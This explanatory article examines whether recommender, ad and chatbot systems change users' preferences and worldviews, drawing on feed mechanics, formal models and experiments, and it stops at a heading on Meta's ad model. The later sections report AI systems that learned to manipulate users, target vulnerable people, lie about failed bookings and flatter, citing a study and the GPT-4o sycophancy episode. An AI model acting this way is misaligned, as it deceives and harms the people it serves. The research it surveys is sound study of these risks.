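# Using machine learning to change people's preferences and worldviews, compared with advertising

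## How feeds and advertising systems learn from behaviour

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees, using predictions learned from past behaviour. Social networks, video sites and online shops all use recommender systems, and advertising platforms use similar systems to choose which ad each visitor sees. These systems learn from engagement, which means observable reactions such as clicks, likes, watch time and return visits. Advertising systems also learn from conversions, which are purchases, sign-ups or other actions that an advertiser wants.

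Since 2018 several AI researchers have argued that software which learns what people react to may also change what those people want and believe. A related argument is that somebody who controlled a feed, or a chatbot trained in a similar way, might deliberately use it to spread a chosen belief, much as an advertiser uses ads to sell a product. Advertising is a useful comparison because it already uses these methods at enormous scale and because sales can be counted. But a method that prompts a single act, such as a purchase, will not necessarily change a worldview, the connected set of beliefs and values through which a person judges many separate questions.

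### The learning loop

Each time somebody opens a feed, software gathers candidate items, predicts how that person would react to each one and ranks them. It then records what the person does, and those records become training data for the next version of the model. X (2026), formerly Twitter, has published code for its For You feed, so outsiders can read how one large system carries out most of these steps. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* dates the release to 20 January 2026; X extended it in May.

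Candidates on X come from two places: recent posts by accounts the user follows, and a search across the rest of the network. The search relies on a "two-tower" model. One neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the posts whose numbers best match the user's become candidates. Filters then drop duplicates, old posts and blocked accounts. Next a transformer, the kind of neural network that also underlies chatbots, reads the user's history and estimates the probability of fifteen different reactions to each post, from a like or a reply to a report for abuse. The feed ranks posts by a weighted sum:

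score = Σ (weight of reaction × predicted probability of reaction)

Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights. X's engineers also lower the scores of authors who would otherwise appear repeatedly, but they don't write rules about which subjects suit which reader. The model learns that from past reactions.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the formula works. Ana opens her feed, and the candidates include a video about restoring an old bicycle and an angry post about a new cycle lane.

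| Reaction | Weight | Bicycle video | Angry post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 8% | 5% |
| Reply | 10 | 1% | 6% |
| Staying to the end | 0.5 | 40% | 30% |
| "Not interested" | −5 | 3% | 6% |
| **Score** | | **0.23** | **0.50** |

The angry post ranks above the video almost entirely because replies have a weight of 10. With a weight of 2, the video would score 0.15 and the post 0.02, so the video would rank first. People at the company choose this weight, while the predictions come from data.

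Ana scrolls past the angry post and watches the video to the end. The log records the completed view as a 1, whereas the model had estimated 0.40. Retraining adjusts the model's parameters so that its estimate for similar people and videos rises slightly, perhaps to 0.42. Ana's own history has also changed, so tomorrow's search returns more about bicycles. A month later, bicycles fill a fifth of her feed and she has bought a set of tools, though nobody at the company planned any of this.

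People who make content also respond to the loop. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* gives the example of American politicians who learned to be less civil because uncivil posts drew more attention. A feed can therefore change what is available to everyone, including users whose tastes have stayed the same.

Advertising systems replace the simple ranking with an auction. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, first cuts tens of millions of ads to a few thousand, according to a company statement in MediaPost's *Meta Discloses 'Andromeda' Ad Retrieval*. Larger models then estimate each remaining ad's value to the viewer and the advertiser. Meta (2024) explains that the whole process must happen almost at once because a delay would disrupt the viewer's experience.

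Suppose a bicycle shop will pay $5 for a purchase and the model estimates a 1% chance that Ana will buy. Showing her the shop's ad is then worth an average of 5 cents to the platform. A car dealer offers $20 for a test drive, but Ana has only a 0.2% chance of booking one, so the dealer's ad is worth 4 cents and the shop wins despite its lower bid. Real auctions usually also adjust for the quality of the ad, but they still depend mainly on a prediction of what one person will do next. Microtargeting is practitioners' term for choosing or writing different messages for different people based on such data.

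According to Meta (2025), its main advertising model, GEM, learns from how people behave with ordinary posts as well as ads, because clicks and conversions are rare among the billions of interactions between users and ads each day. GEM can take in sequences of thousands of past events per person. It passes what it learns to hundreds of smaller models that serve the ads, and Meta retrains it continuously on new data. Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) reports that the computation used to train GEM grew fourfold in twelve months. Meta also plans a single engagement model that would rank ads and ordinary posts together.

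### Prediction, testing and planning ahead

Feeds and advertising systems learn mainly through four methods, which differ in how far into the future they account for effects. In supervised prediction, engineers give a model past examples with their outcomes and adjust it until its estimates fit. X's reaction model and Meta's GEM both learn this way. Training rewards such a model for predicting Ana's reaction correctly, but not for making her easier to predict next month.

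An A/B test compares two versions of a system by assigning users to them at random. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, gives typical results. A new recommender raised time spent in the company's two apps by 0.54% and 1.24%. These gains are small, but a company that tests all year can keep every improvement. AI agents now do part of this work. In a deployment described in *AutoLR* (2026), they propose a change to a ranking system, write the code, train the model and evaluate it on past data, while engineers decide which changes enter a live test and which reach all users.

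A bandit algorithm tests options during normal use. It mostly shows the option that has done best so far, sometimes tries another to learn more, and shifts traffic as results come in. It scores each choice only by its immediate reward. X does not mention bandits in its account of its feed, and neither does Meta in its account of GEM, so the use of bandits in these large systems is less well documented publicly than the use of prediction or A/B testing.

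Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that raise a total reward over time. What sets it apart is the optimisation horizon: how far into the future the system counts rewards when it chooses an action. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, offer a compact example from music streaming. Each track earns 1 point if the listener likes it, plus a tenth of the fraction played, and the system maximises

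R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ = 0.9

where r₀ is the reward from the current track, r₁ the reward from the next one, and so on. A like ten tracks later counts for about 35% of a like now, and a like fifty tracks later for about half of one percent. If the sum stops after its first term, the problem becomes a bandit problem. On recorded listening data, the method achieved a higher estimated reward per session than models trained only to predict the next track.

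Large platforms have also used reinforcement learning on live users. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls YouTube's recommender the clearest public example. The learned policy chose from around a million videos and was only one part of the recommender. Engineers judged it on viewing time. It had to learn mostly from logs of what earlier systems had shown, because each new experiment meant showing videos to real users. *RecoMind* (2025) reports significant engagement gains from a live trial on a video streaming platform, where the goal was satisfaction within a session.

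Kuaishou's OneRec replaces the usual stages with one model that generates recommendations directly. In 2025 it handled about a quarter of the requests in the company's main apps. Its engineers train it partly by reinforcement learning against a reward model, which predicts a score, such as likely engagement, that another model is trained to increase. Matveev and colleagues argue that deployments like this one align the recommender with the reward model but do not optimise long-term reward.

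Published accounts show big feeds using reinforcement learning with horizons of one reaction or one session. They do not show a feed trained to shape a user's development over months, although companies choose what to publish. A/B testing can add a longer horizon. Kuaishou, for example, tracks a seven-day measure of how long users keep coming back. If a company keeps the versions that do well on a measure like that, it selects for effects on users that last beyond the model's own horizon.

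### Behaviour, preference, attitude and worldview

Ana's logs show that she watches more bicycle videos than she did a month ago. This change in behaviour doesn't prove that she likes bicycles more, because the feed has also changed what it offers her. She may have liked bicycles just as much before but been offered fewer videos about them.

A preference shift is a change in what a person wants or likes, not in what the feed offers. To detect one, a researcher could give Ana the same choice before and after a period of using the feed, ideally outside the feed itself, and see whether she picks differently. A different pick could still come from new information, since a person who learns that a repair course exists may sign up for it even if her tastes haven't changed. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, compare the difficulty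 to the observer effect in science, because a system that learns preferences from behaviour often changes those preferences in the process.

An attitude is a person's evaluation of one policy, person or thing. Ana might come to support a new cycle lane, and a single survey question could detect that. If her worldview changed, she would also judge fuel taxes, housing, policing and perhaps her brother's choice of car differently, and for connected reasons. Researchers who ask only about the cycle lane can't tell whether her worldview has changed or only her opinion of the lane. They would need to ask about subjects that the messages never raised, and ask again months later.

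Platforms record billions of behaviours but have little data on the other three. This hardly affects advertisers, since a purchase is a behaviour, but it is a serious obstacle for anyone hoping to spread a worldview, because the loop needs a score to train on and there is little data to compute one from.

### How researchers measure a change

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to receive a message or conversation inside a questionnaire, then compare their answers with a control group's. This isolates the effect of the message well, but nearly everyone assigned the message reads it, which rarely happens in daily life. A field experiment randomises people while they use a product or live much as usual. They can ignore the message, close the app or hear the opposite view from a friend, so field results are better evidence of what a real campaign would achieve. Those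 results are harder to get, because the researcher often needs the cooperation of the company that runs the product.

Percentages and percentage points are easy to confuse. If 40% of one group and 43% of another support a policy, the gap is 3 percentage points, but support is 7.5% higher in the second group. The distinction matters most when the starting rate is low. Meta credits GEM with a 5% increase in ad conversions on Instagram. At a hypothetical starting rate of one conversion per 1,000 views, that increase would add one conversion per 20,000 views.

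Attitude studies use different scales, so researchers often divide a change by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers vary. On a 100-point scale with an SD of 25, a shift of 2.5 points is an effect of 0.1 SD. That would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile.

The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect of being assigned to a treatment, including on people who never received it. Suppose researchers offer 1,000 people a new feed, 400 switch it on, and their support for some policy rises by 5 points while the other 600 do not change. The intention-to-treat effect is 2 points, averaged across all 1,000 people. This better reflects the offer's effect on a population than the 5-point rise does, and it keeps the comparison fair, because people who choose to switch on a new feed may differ from people who don't.

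### Where the worry comes from

François Chollet, then an AI engineer at Google, raised an early version of the concern in a widely shared Twitter thread in March 2018, the week Facebook's founder responded publicly to the Cambridge Analytica data scandal. Nautilus' *Is Facebook Really Scarier Than Google?* (2018) reported his argument that a company that decides for many years which news a person sees, and who sees that person's own posts, is "in effect, in control of your political beliefs and your worldview".

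Chollet treats the user as part of a control loop. The operator observes a person's state of mind, predicts how different items would change it, shows the item expected to change it as intended, and observes again. The operator can also choose who sees a person's posts. If Ana posts an opinion that the operator favours, the feed shows it to people who will applaud. If the operator dislikes her opinion, the feed shows it to people who will attack her for it. Chollet accepted that existing feeds had no explicit political goal, but he worried that someone could give them one. He worked for Google, a competitor of Facebook, and insisted that the threat did not apply to Google. The larger weakness in his argument is that he did not prove that controlling what people read gives an operator control over what they believe.

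Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that an algorithm told to maximise clicks can do better by changing users so that their clicks are easier to predict than by finding items they like. In his account, people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm would push users towards extremes even if nobody intended it to. Russell repeated the argument to a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023). He based the claim that algorithms manipulate users on theory and simulations, and the link between extreme views and predictability on common sense. He also complained that company secrecy prevented large-scale experiments to test for manipulation.

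The common-sense step is open to doubt, since someone who watches only baking videos is very predictable but not at all extreme. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, but doubts that existing ones do. Its reasoning is that changing people is hard, so any gain from doing so would probably be lost in the noise or be trivial compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. One reply points out that Facebook had experimented with using reinforcement learning to manage its notifications, which could in theory create an incentive to change users.

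Whether a recommender has a direct incentive to manipulate users depends largely on how far ahead it is trained to optimise. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues locate that incentive in long-horizon training, which the public record of large feeds does not clearly show. They also point out that whatever a feed shows will influence its users somehow, which holds despite the forum's objection. A company's choice of recommender therefore affects how its users change, even if the system has no incentive to change them.

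In *Persuasion Tools*, a 2020 essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel Kokotajlo considered how machine learning could be used deliberately to persuade people. He labelled the essay as speculation. He listed tools that already existed in weak form, including "analyzers", which test and target messages as political campaigns do, and "feeders", which select people's news. He wrote that chatbots with millions of users might come next, first optimised for engagement and then retrained to persuade people that a government is good or an ideology true. He also argued that language models make it easy to measure something as nuanced as a user's ideology, and that engineers can train a system to change whatever they can measure.

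He expected ideologies to use such tools on their own members as well as on outsiders, and thought this would probably leave the world with fewer and stronger ideologies. But he also thought that progress would "probably be gradual and slow", that defences would improve as well, and that society's ability to reason together would deteriorate without collapsing. He gave a 5% chance that the problem would prove more important than AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

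## Formal models and simulations of systems that change their users

Russell claims that a system rewarded for clicks can gain by changing people, and researchers can study this incentive without recruiting participants. They specify the system's reward for each action and how a person responds, then calculate or simulate which behaviour produces the most reward. The results describe the system's incentives but don't test how real people respond, because the researchers assume those responses.

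### Why changing the user can pay

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a task. It has four parts: the states the world can be in, the actions available to the system, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The reward function stays fixed, which works for chess because the value of a win doesn't change. But a person's opinion of a video can change, and earlier recommendations may help change it.

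Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the description to cover such changes. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of world states, A is the set of actions the system can take, and Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how the person judges an outcome, such as beliefs, emotions and preferences. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The transition function, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), gives the probability of the next world state s′ and cognitive state θ′ after the system takes action a. An action can therefore change the standard by which the person judges later actions.

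In their main example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob dislikes such content. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who likes it, and he remains one until the system stops showing it, when he returns to his natural state.

| Bob's state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | +10 | −100 |
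| Influenced | −100 | +100 |

A recommender trained by reinforcement learning on engagement adds up reactions as they arrive. Each step therefore gets the score that Bob gives it in his state at that moment:

U = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The first conspiracy video reaches Bob in his natural state and scores −100. Every later one reaches a Bob who likes it and scores 100. Over H steps the total is

−100 + 100(H − 1)

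which is zero at two steps and positive from three onwards. Doing nothing earns 10 a step. Over two steps the system does better to leave Bob alone, by 20 to 0. Over three steps influence wins by 100 to 30, and over ten by 800 to 100. The best policy from then on is to show Bob conspiracy theories all the time, although he would have refused them at the start. The system needs no goal concerning Bob's beliefs for this to happen. It only has to count enough of the future.

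The same arithmetic works for any lasting change that has a one-off cost. If a person yields *a* points a step before the change and *b* points after it, and the change costs *c* points once, influence pays when

H > c / (b − a)

For Bob, c is 200, because the first step scores −100 and later ones score 100. Since b − a is 90, the threshold is 200/90, or about 2.2 steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with two cognitive states and an irreversible change between them. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than it ever could without it, a long enough horizon makes influence the best policy. Discounting future rewards removes the incentive only if the discount is steep. With no fixed end, influencing Bob yields more discounted reward than leaving him alone whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.55. Matveev and colleagues used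 0.9 for their music recommender.

A philosopher might object to adding −100 from one version of Bob to +100 from another, as if both used the same scale. Carroll and colleagues accept that such sums are contested. Counting clicks in an engagement log still involves this comparison, because each click counts equally whichever version of Bob makes it.

### Judging by the preferences a person started with

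One remedy is to score every step by the preferences Bob had at the start, so that changing them doesn't raise the system's score. This works if Bob starts in his natural state, because conspiracy content then scores −100 every time and the system doesn't show it to him.

Suppose instead that Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the engineers measure his preferences. Every conspiracy video then permanently scores 100. If Bob later loses interest by chance and never wants to see such videos again, the system still gets the most reward by pushing him back, because its reward doesn't depend on what he currently wants. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Measuring his preferences again periodically may not help, since if the system has kept Bob in the influenced state, he will say he wants to stay there. They also describe a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a man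 who, at the time, approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot would encourage those habits even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

Scoring a system by its user's initial preferences can also push the user away from those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though the life would make him miserable. An assistant that serves his initial ambition urges him on until he becomes a poet, and keeps urging him even though he now hates being one.

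A rule of always trusting the uninfluenced person, such as natural Bob, would also forbid some influence that many people approve of. Carroll and colleagues describe a tired woman on a sofa whose AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge, but she is glad of it once she is up and energetic. Many people would approve of this nudge and object to the conspiracy videos, yet the researchers give the two cases exactly the same numbers, so no formula that uses only those numbers can allow one and forbid the other. They compare eight candidate objectives and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system often does nothing.

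### A path through the user's opinions

The example of Bob assumes that the system can change him. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) ask where such an effect would arise in an ordinary recommender. They draw a causal influence diagram, which uses different shapes for decisions, facts about the world and rewards, with arrows showing which affect which.

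The simplest diagram runs from a recommendation to the user's logged behaviour and from there to the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that it omits something. They imagine two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics, while the other clicked because his friends were in the photographs. Their logs are identical, yet she is more likely to open an article about national politics. Clicks therefore depend on something the log does not contain, and the researchers add it to the diagram as a hidden variable for the user's opinions and interests. Since reading can change what people think, they also draw an arrow from each recommendation to the user's later opinions. The diagram now contains this path:

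recommendation → hidden opinion → later clicks → reward

A system whose reward includes later clicks can increase that reward through this path by changing the user's opinion, which Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering. User tampering is learnable if influencing opinions would raise the expected reward. A system exploits it if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations did not affect opinions. Engineers cannot easily remove the path by redesigning the log, because a recommender works only if past behaviour carries information about what the user likes. Kasirzadeh and Evans include the diagram's arrow from recommendation to opinion as a possibility and make no claim about how strong the effect is.

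They then built a small simulation to test whether a standard algorithm would use the path. The system makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for every click. There are five simulated users. The "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two. The "moderate left" user starts at 30% for left-wing, 25% for centrist and 10% for right-wing articles. Two right-wing users mirror these, and a centrist prefers centrist articles. The system's only inputs are how often it has recommended each source and how many clicks each has received.

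The model also includes a rule for polarisation. Each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, her chance of clicking on left-wing articles rises, up to a ceiling of 75%, and the reverse holds for right-wing users. The rule does not affect the centrist.

They trained the system by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the total future reward from each action in each situation, and then ran 10,000 test episodes for each user. With left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the episode trying left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the user's politics. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, although these users seldom clicked on them. In the second half it showed left-wing articles, which the users now clicked on more often. With right-wing users, the pattern was the same but with left and right swapped. The system could not polarise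 the centrist user and showed him mostly what he already liked. The pattern also appeared with new simulated users who were not part of the training.

A rough calculation shows how this can increase total clicks. Showing the strong left user seven right-wing articles instead of left-wing ones loses about two clicks. If those seven articles raised her click rate from 40% to the ceiling, she would click on about eleven of the last fifteen recommendations instead of six.

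Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the system with a crude alternative that recommends at random for the first third of the episode and then sticks to whichever source has done best. The alternative earned a similar reward. They find this worrying because training repeatedly settled on the polarising strategy when a safer one was nearly as good. But the random phase also shows left-wing users about three right-wing articles, so the alternative polarises people too, by accident. The comparison therefore does not measure how much reward a feed would lose if it avoided polarising anyone.

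### Why short horizons help only partly

A system that counted only the next step would leave Bob alone, but Carroll and colleagues explain why a short horizon is an incomplete safeguard. Shortening the horizon rules out influence that takes many steps to carry out and makes influence with a delayed payoff less worthwhile, but it also makes the system ignore delayed costs. Clickbait earns a click now and erodes the user's trust later, so a system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait every time, while one that looks further may avoid it. YouTube's engineers explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

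A short horizon can also fail to do what its designer intended. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study algorithms that change their own future inputs, such as a news feed that drives away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. They call an incentive present if the behaviour would raise the algorithm's score, and revealed if the algorithm would learn the behaviour with enough training. Looking only one step ahead should keep the incentive hidden, but it is still present, and a change in training can reveal it.

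Their test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now but lowers the next step's reward by a full point. Cooperating represents changing the environment now to earn more reward later, which is the behaviour the designer wants to prevent. A learner that counts only the immediate reward should defect every time.

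Simple learners did so. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest fifth. Each learner still counted only its immediate reward, but those that happened to cooperate created better conditions for themselves and scored higher, so the outer loop copied them and cooperation spread. This happened more often with larger populations and more frequent replacement. In a separate test without an outer loop, a Q-learning system that counted only the immediate reward kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. A learner that cooperates now has usually cooperated on the previous move too, so it tends to credit its current move with the benefit of the previous one.

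Like the outer loop, A/B testing of feeds can select for effects beyond the model's own horizon, because it keeps the winning versions. Krueger and colleagues did not study A/B tests, which are far slower than their outer loop and involve human decisions.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. At each step, a reader arrives, the system chooses which type of article to put at the top, and the reader clicks on something. Readers become more interested in whatever topic the system puts first, and those who like what they see come back more often. Across 20 trials, recommenders with the outer loop predicted clicks more accurately. They also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster, and moved interests further overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader usually made up almost the whole audience. The extra shift appeared only among recommenders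 that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. Below that level, the outer loop caused less shift than ordinary training did. The researchers stress that they built the shift into the simulation. They found that a different training method increased it, although they left the score unchanged.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, keeps moving each learner to a different copy of the environment so that it cannot benefit from the effects of its own earlier actions. This cut cooperation almost to normal levels in most versions of the prisoner's dilemma test, but did not work well in the news recommender.

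### Estimating a shift and penalising it

If designers cannot rely on a short horizon, they could try to measure preference shifts directly and penalize the system for causing them. Carroll and colleagues tested this idea in a 2022 study of recommenders. The approach requires a forecast of how people's preferences would change under a new recommender, a baseline, and a measure of the difference between the two.

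The forecast is difficult because the researchers can observe clicks but not preferences. They represent a person's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and the chosen item as another list, xₜ. The item's value to the person is xₜ·uₜ, calculated by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. They assume a known rule linking preferences to choices, under which a person is more likely to pick an item with a higher value. A transformer reads a user's past recommendations and choices and estimates the user's next preferences. The choice rule converts this estimate into predicted clicks, and training adjusts the transformer until its predictions fit the real clicks. To forecast the effect of an untried recommender, the researchers let it make recommendations to the model, feed the simulated choices back in, and repeat.

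For the baseline they wanted to know how preferences would develop if the recommender had no say. Ideally they would study people who could see all available content and choose freely. As a substitute they use a recommender that picks items at random, and they call the resulting changes natural preference shifts. They then measure how far a recommender π departs from such a "safe" path:

D = Σ E[ xₜ·uₜ(π) − xₜ·uₜ(safe) ]

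The formula compares how much a person now values the items she chose under the recommender with how much she would have valued them without it. Suppose Ana values a bicycle video at 0.9 after a month on her feed, but would have valued it at only 0.2 after a month of random videos. The video adds 0.7 to the total. If she would have come to like bicycles just as much anyway, it adds nothing.

The penalty rewards items that also suit the earlier and the alternative versions of the person:

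reward = xₜ·uₜ(π) + ν₁ xₜ·u₀ + ν₂ xₜ·uₜ(random)

Here u₀ represents the person's initial preferences, and ν₁ and ν₂ are the weights on the extra terms. Carroll and colleagues gave all three terms equal weight.

They tested the method on simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle. The users start with roughly the same preferences, and their choices are less random when their preferences lie in either of two regions of the circle. A recommender therefore gets more engagement if it moves users into those regions, which is a simple case of Russell's argument about predictability. The table gives results for the "oracle" setting, in which the researchers trained the recommenders directly on the simulated users and could read their true preferences. "Myopic" systems look one step ahead, and long-horizon systems use reinforcement learning.

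| Chosen items, judged by | Myopic, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Myopic, with penalty | Long-horizon, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural-shift preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| **Summed score** | **9.69** | **6.33** | **12.90** | **16.05** |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system earned the most engagement and drove users into a narrow region of the circle. Judged by users' original preferences, or by those they would have developed naturally, the items they now chose had slightly negative value. The myopic system pushed users the same way, but less strongly. Adding the penalty raised the long-horizon system's summed score from 6.33 to 16.05 and reduced its distance from the natural path from 8.58 to 0.71.

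A higher sum was expected because the penalty trains the system on the quantities being summed. The drop in engagement, from 7.49 to 5.28 (about 30%), is more informative. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but a company that considers a half-percent gain in viewing time a success would probably disagree.

Real platforms have no oracle, so the researchers repeated the training with the learned model in place of the simulated users. The method still worked: the system trained without a penalty scored 3.36 on the users' true preferences, and the one trained with a penalty scored 15.52. Scores estimated with the learned model were less reliable. The unpenalised system's estimated score was 7.17, more than double the true figure, which greatly understated how much the system was changing people. The estimates still ranked the two systems correctly.

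The choice of baseline also needs defending. A random feed influences people too, and some of the best recommendations lead people to interests they would never have found by chance. The researchers acknowledge that their method will penalise some harmless shifts. They also say they deliberately chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would manipulate preferences, and that this won't happen in every real setting.

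### The rules that modellers write for users

Each of these simulations depends on a rule for how people respond to what they see, and the rules differ. In the news recommender of Krueger and colleagues, seeing an article on a topic always makes a reader more interested in that topic. In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, seeing a right-wing article makes a left-wing reader more interested in left-wing ones. Showing right-wing articles to left-wing readers, the strategy that worked in the second simulation, would backfire under the first rule by making those readers more interested in right-wing articles. Carroll and colleagues use a third rule, adapted from economics, under which people drift towards preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy.

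The modellers had some evidence for these rules. Krueger and colleagues cite evidence that people find a false news story more credible after seeing it before. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite a field experiment in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation. Such findings may justify the direction of an effect, but they do not establish that thirty recommendations could nearly double a person's appetite for partisan news.

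The size of the incentive matters as much as its direction. Suppose that Bob, once converted, gave the system 11 points a step instead of 100. Influencing him would then increase the system's total score only after 111 steps, so a system that planned over a fifty-step session would not do it. Noise can also keep the system from influencing him. Krueger and colleagues point out that a learner may never act on an incentive if the effect is too hard to learn or if easier ways to raise the score dominate. The sceptics on the Effective Altruism Forum made much the same argument about real feeds.

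The simulations therefore support the claim that if people respond to content in a way that raises a system's later rewards, and training can detect this, the system will tend to exploit it even if nobody asked it to. Only data from real people can show how often those conditions hold.

### Language models trained on users' ratings

Unlike a recommender, which chooses among existing items, a chatbot writes its own content and can tailor it to the reader. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when developers train a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used other language models, rather than a formula, to simulate the users' responses. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that had already gone through safety training. After it held conversations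 and received ratings, the researchers retrained it to produce more of what earned a thumbs-up, and they repeated this cycle until the ratings stopped improving.

The study used four kinds of conversation. In one, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence, and rewarded it for agreeing, so it learned to encourage them. In another, users asked for help with a booking but could not see that the booking tool had failed. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In a third, users asked political questions and rewarded agreement. The chatbot, which already tended to agree, came to endorse even extreme opinions.

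In the remaining setting, which comes closest to changing a person, users were undecided about doing something harmful for the first time. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic because it assumes that the harmful choice turns out well in the short run. Contrary to what Russell feared, the political chatbot adapted to its users' opinions and did not try to change them.

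Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training and did not require a long horizon, since the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. The larger models they tested, with up to 27 billion parameters, behaved similarly.

Most people would not thank a therapist for encouraging drug use, so another version of the therapy experiment used a mixed population. Only some users rewarded harmful advice, and their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up just 2% of the population, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The result held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. The 2% was chosen for the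 experiment, and nobody has shown that this share of real users would behave the same way. But the finding weakens the argument that a system cannot gain from manipulation if most people dislike it.

Targeting also makes the problem harder to find. The trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but did little to stop the behaviour, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the training data. Using a second language model to identify harmful conversations, then removing them from the training data, worked better. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot trained on the filtered data stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to talk users out of booking, which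 the second model was less likely to detect.

The main weakness is that the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues told one language model to rate another as a certain kind of person would, and they ran no trials with real users, partly for ethical reasons. But they cite a concurrent study in which training on people's ratings taught a model to mislead real evaluators about whether its answers were correct.

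A few months later, a related problem appeared in ChatGPT, a much larger system that about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. It began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

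OpenAI's update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company released the update because users had responded well.

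The episode supports part of what the simulations predicted. Training on users' approval contributed to flattery in a real product, and the flattering version did better in an A/B test. The evidence is limited, because OpenAI changed several things at once and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. The flattery was also general, with no sign of the selective targeting that Williams and colleagues found. The company published no measurements of whether users' opinions or wishes changed during those few days.

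In its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Judging by the models in this section, lengthening the horizon in this way could either reduce flattery or increase it. A long-term measure will penalize flattery if users eventually tire of it, as they tire of clickbait, but will reward it if flattery makes users want more of it, as Bob came to want conspiracy theories.

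## What trials of optimised advertising show

OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on users' ratings and unintentionally made it flatter users. Meta has deliberately used a similar method, with clicks in place of ratings, to train a model to write ads that more people click on. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, who all worked at Meta at the time, describe how they built the model, AdLlama, and tested it with tens of thousands of advertisers.

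### How Meta trained a model to write ads

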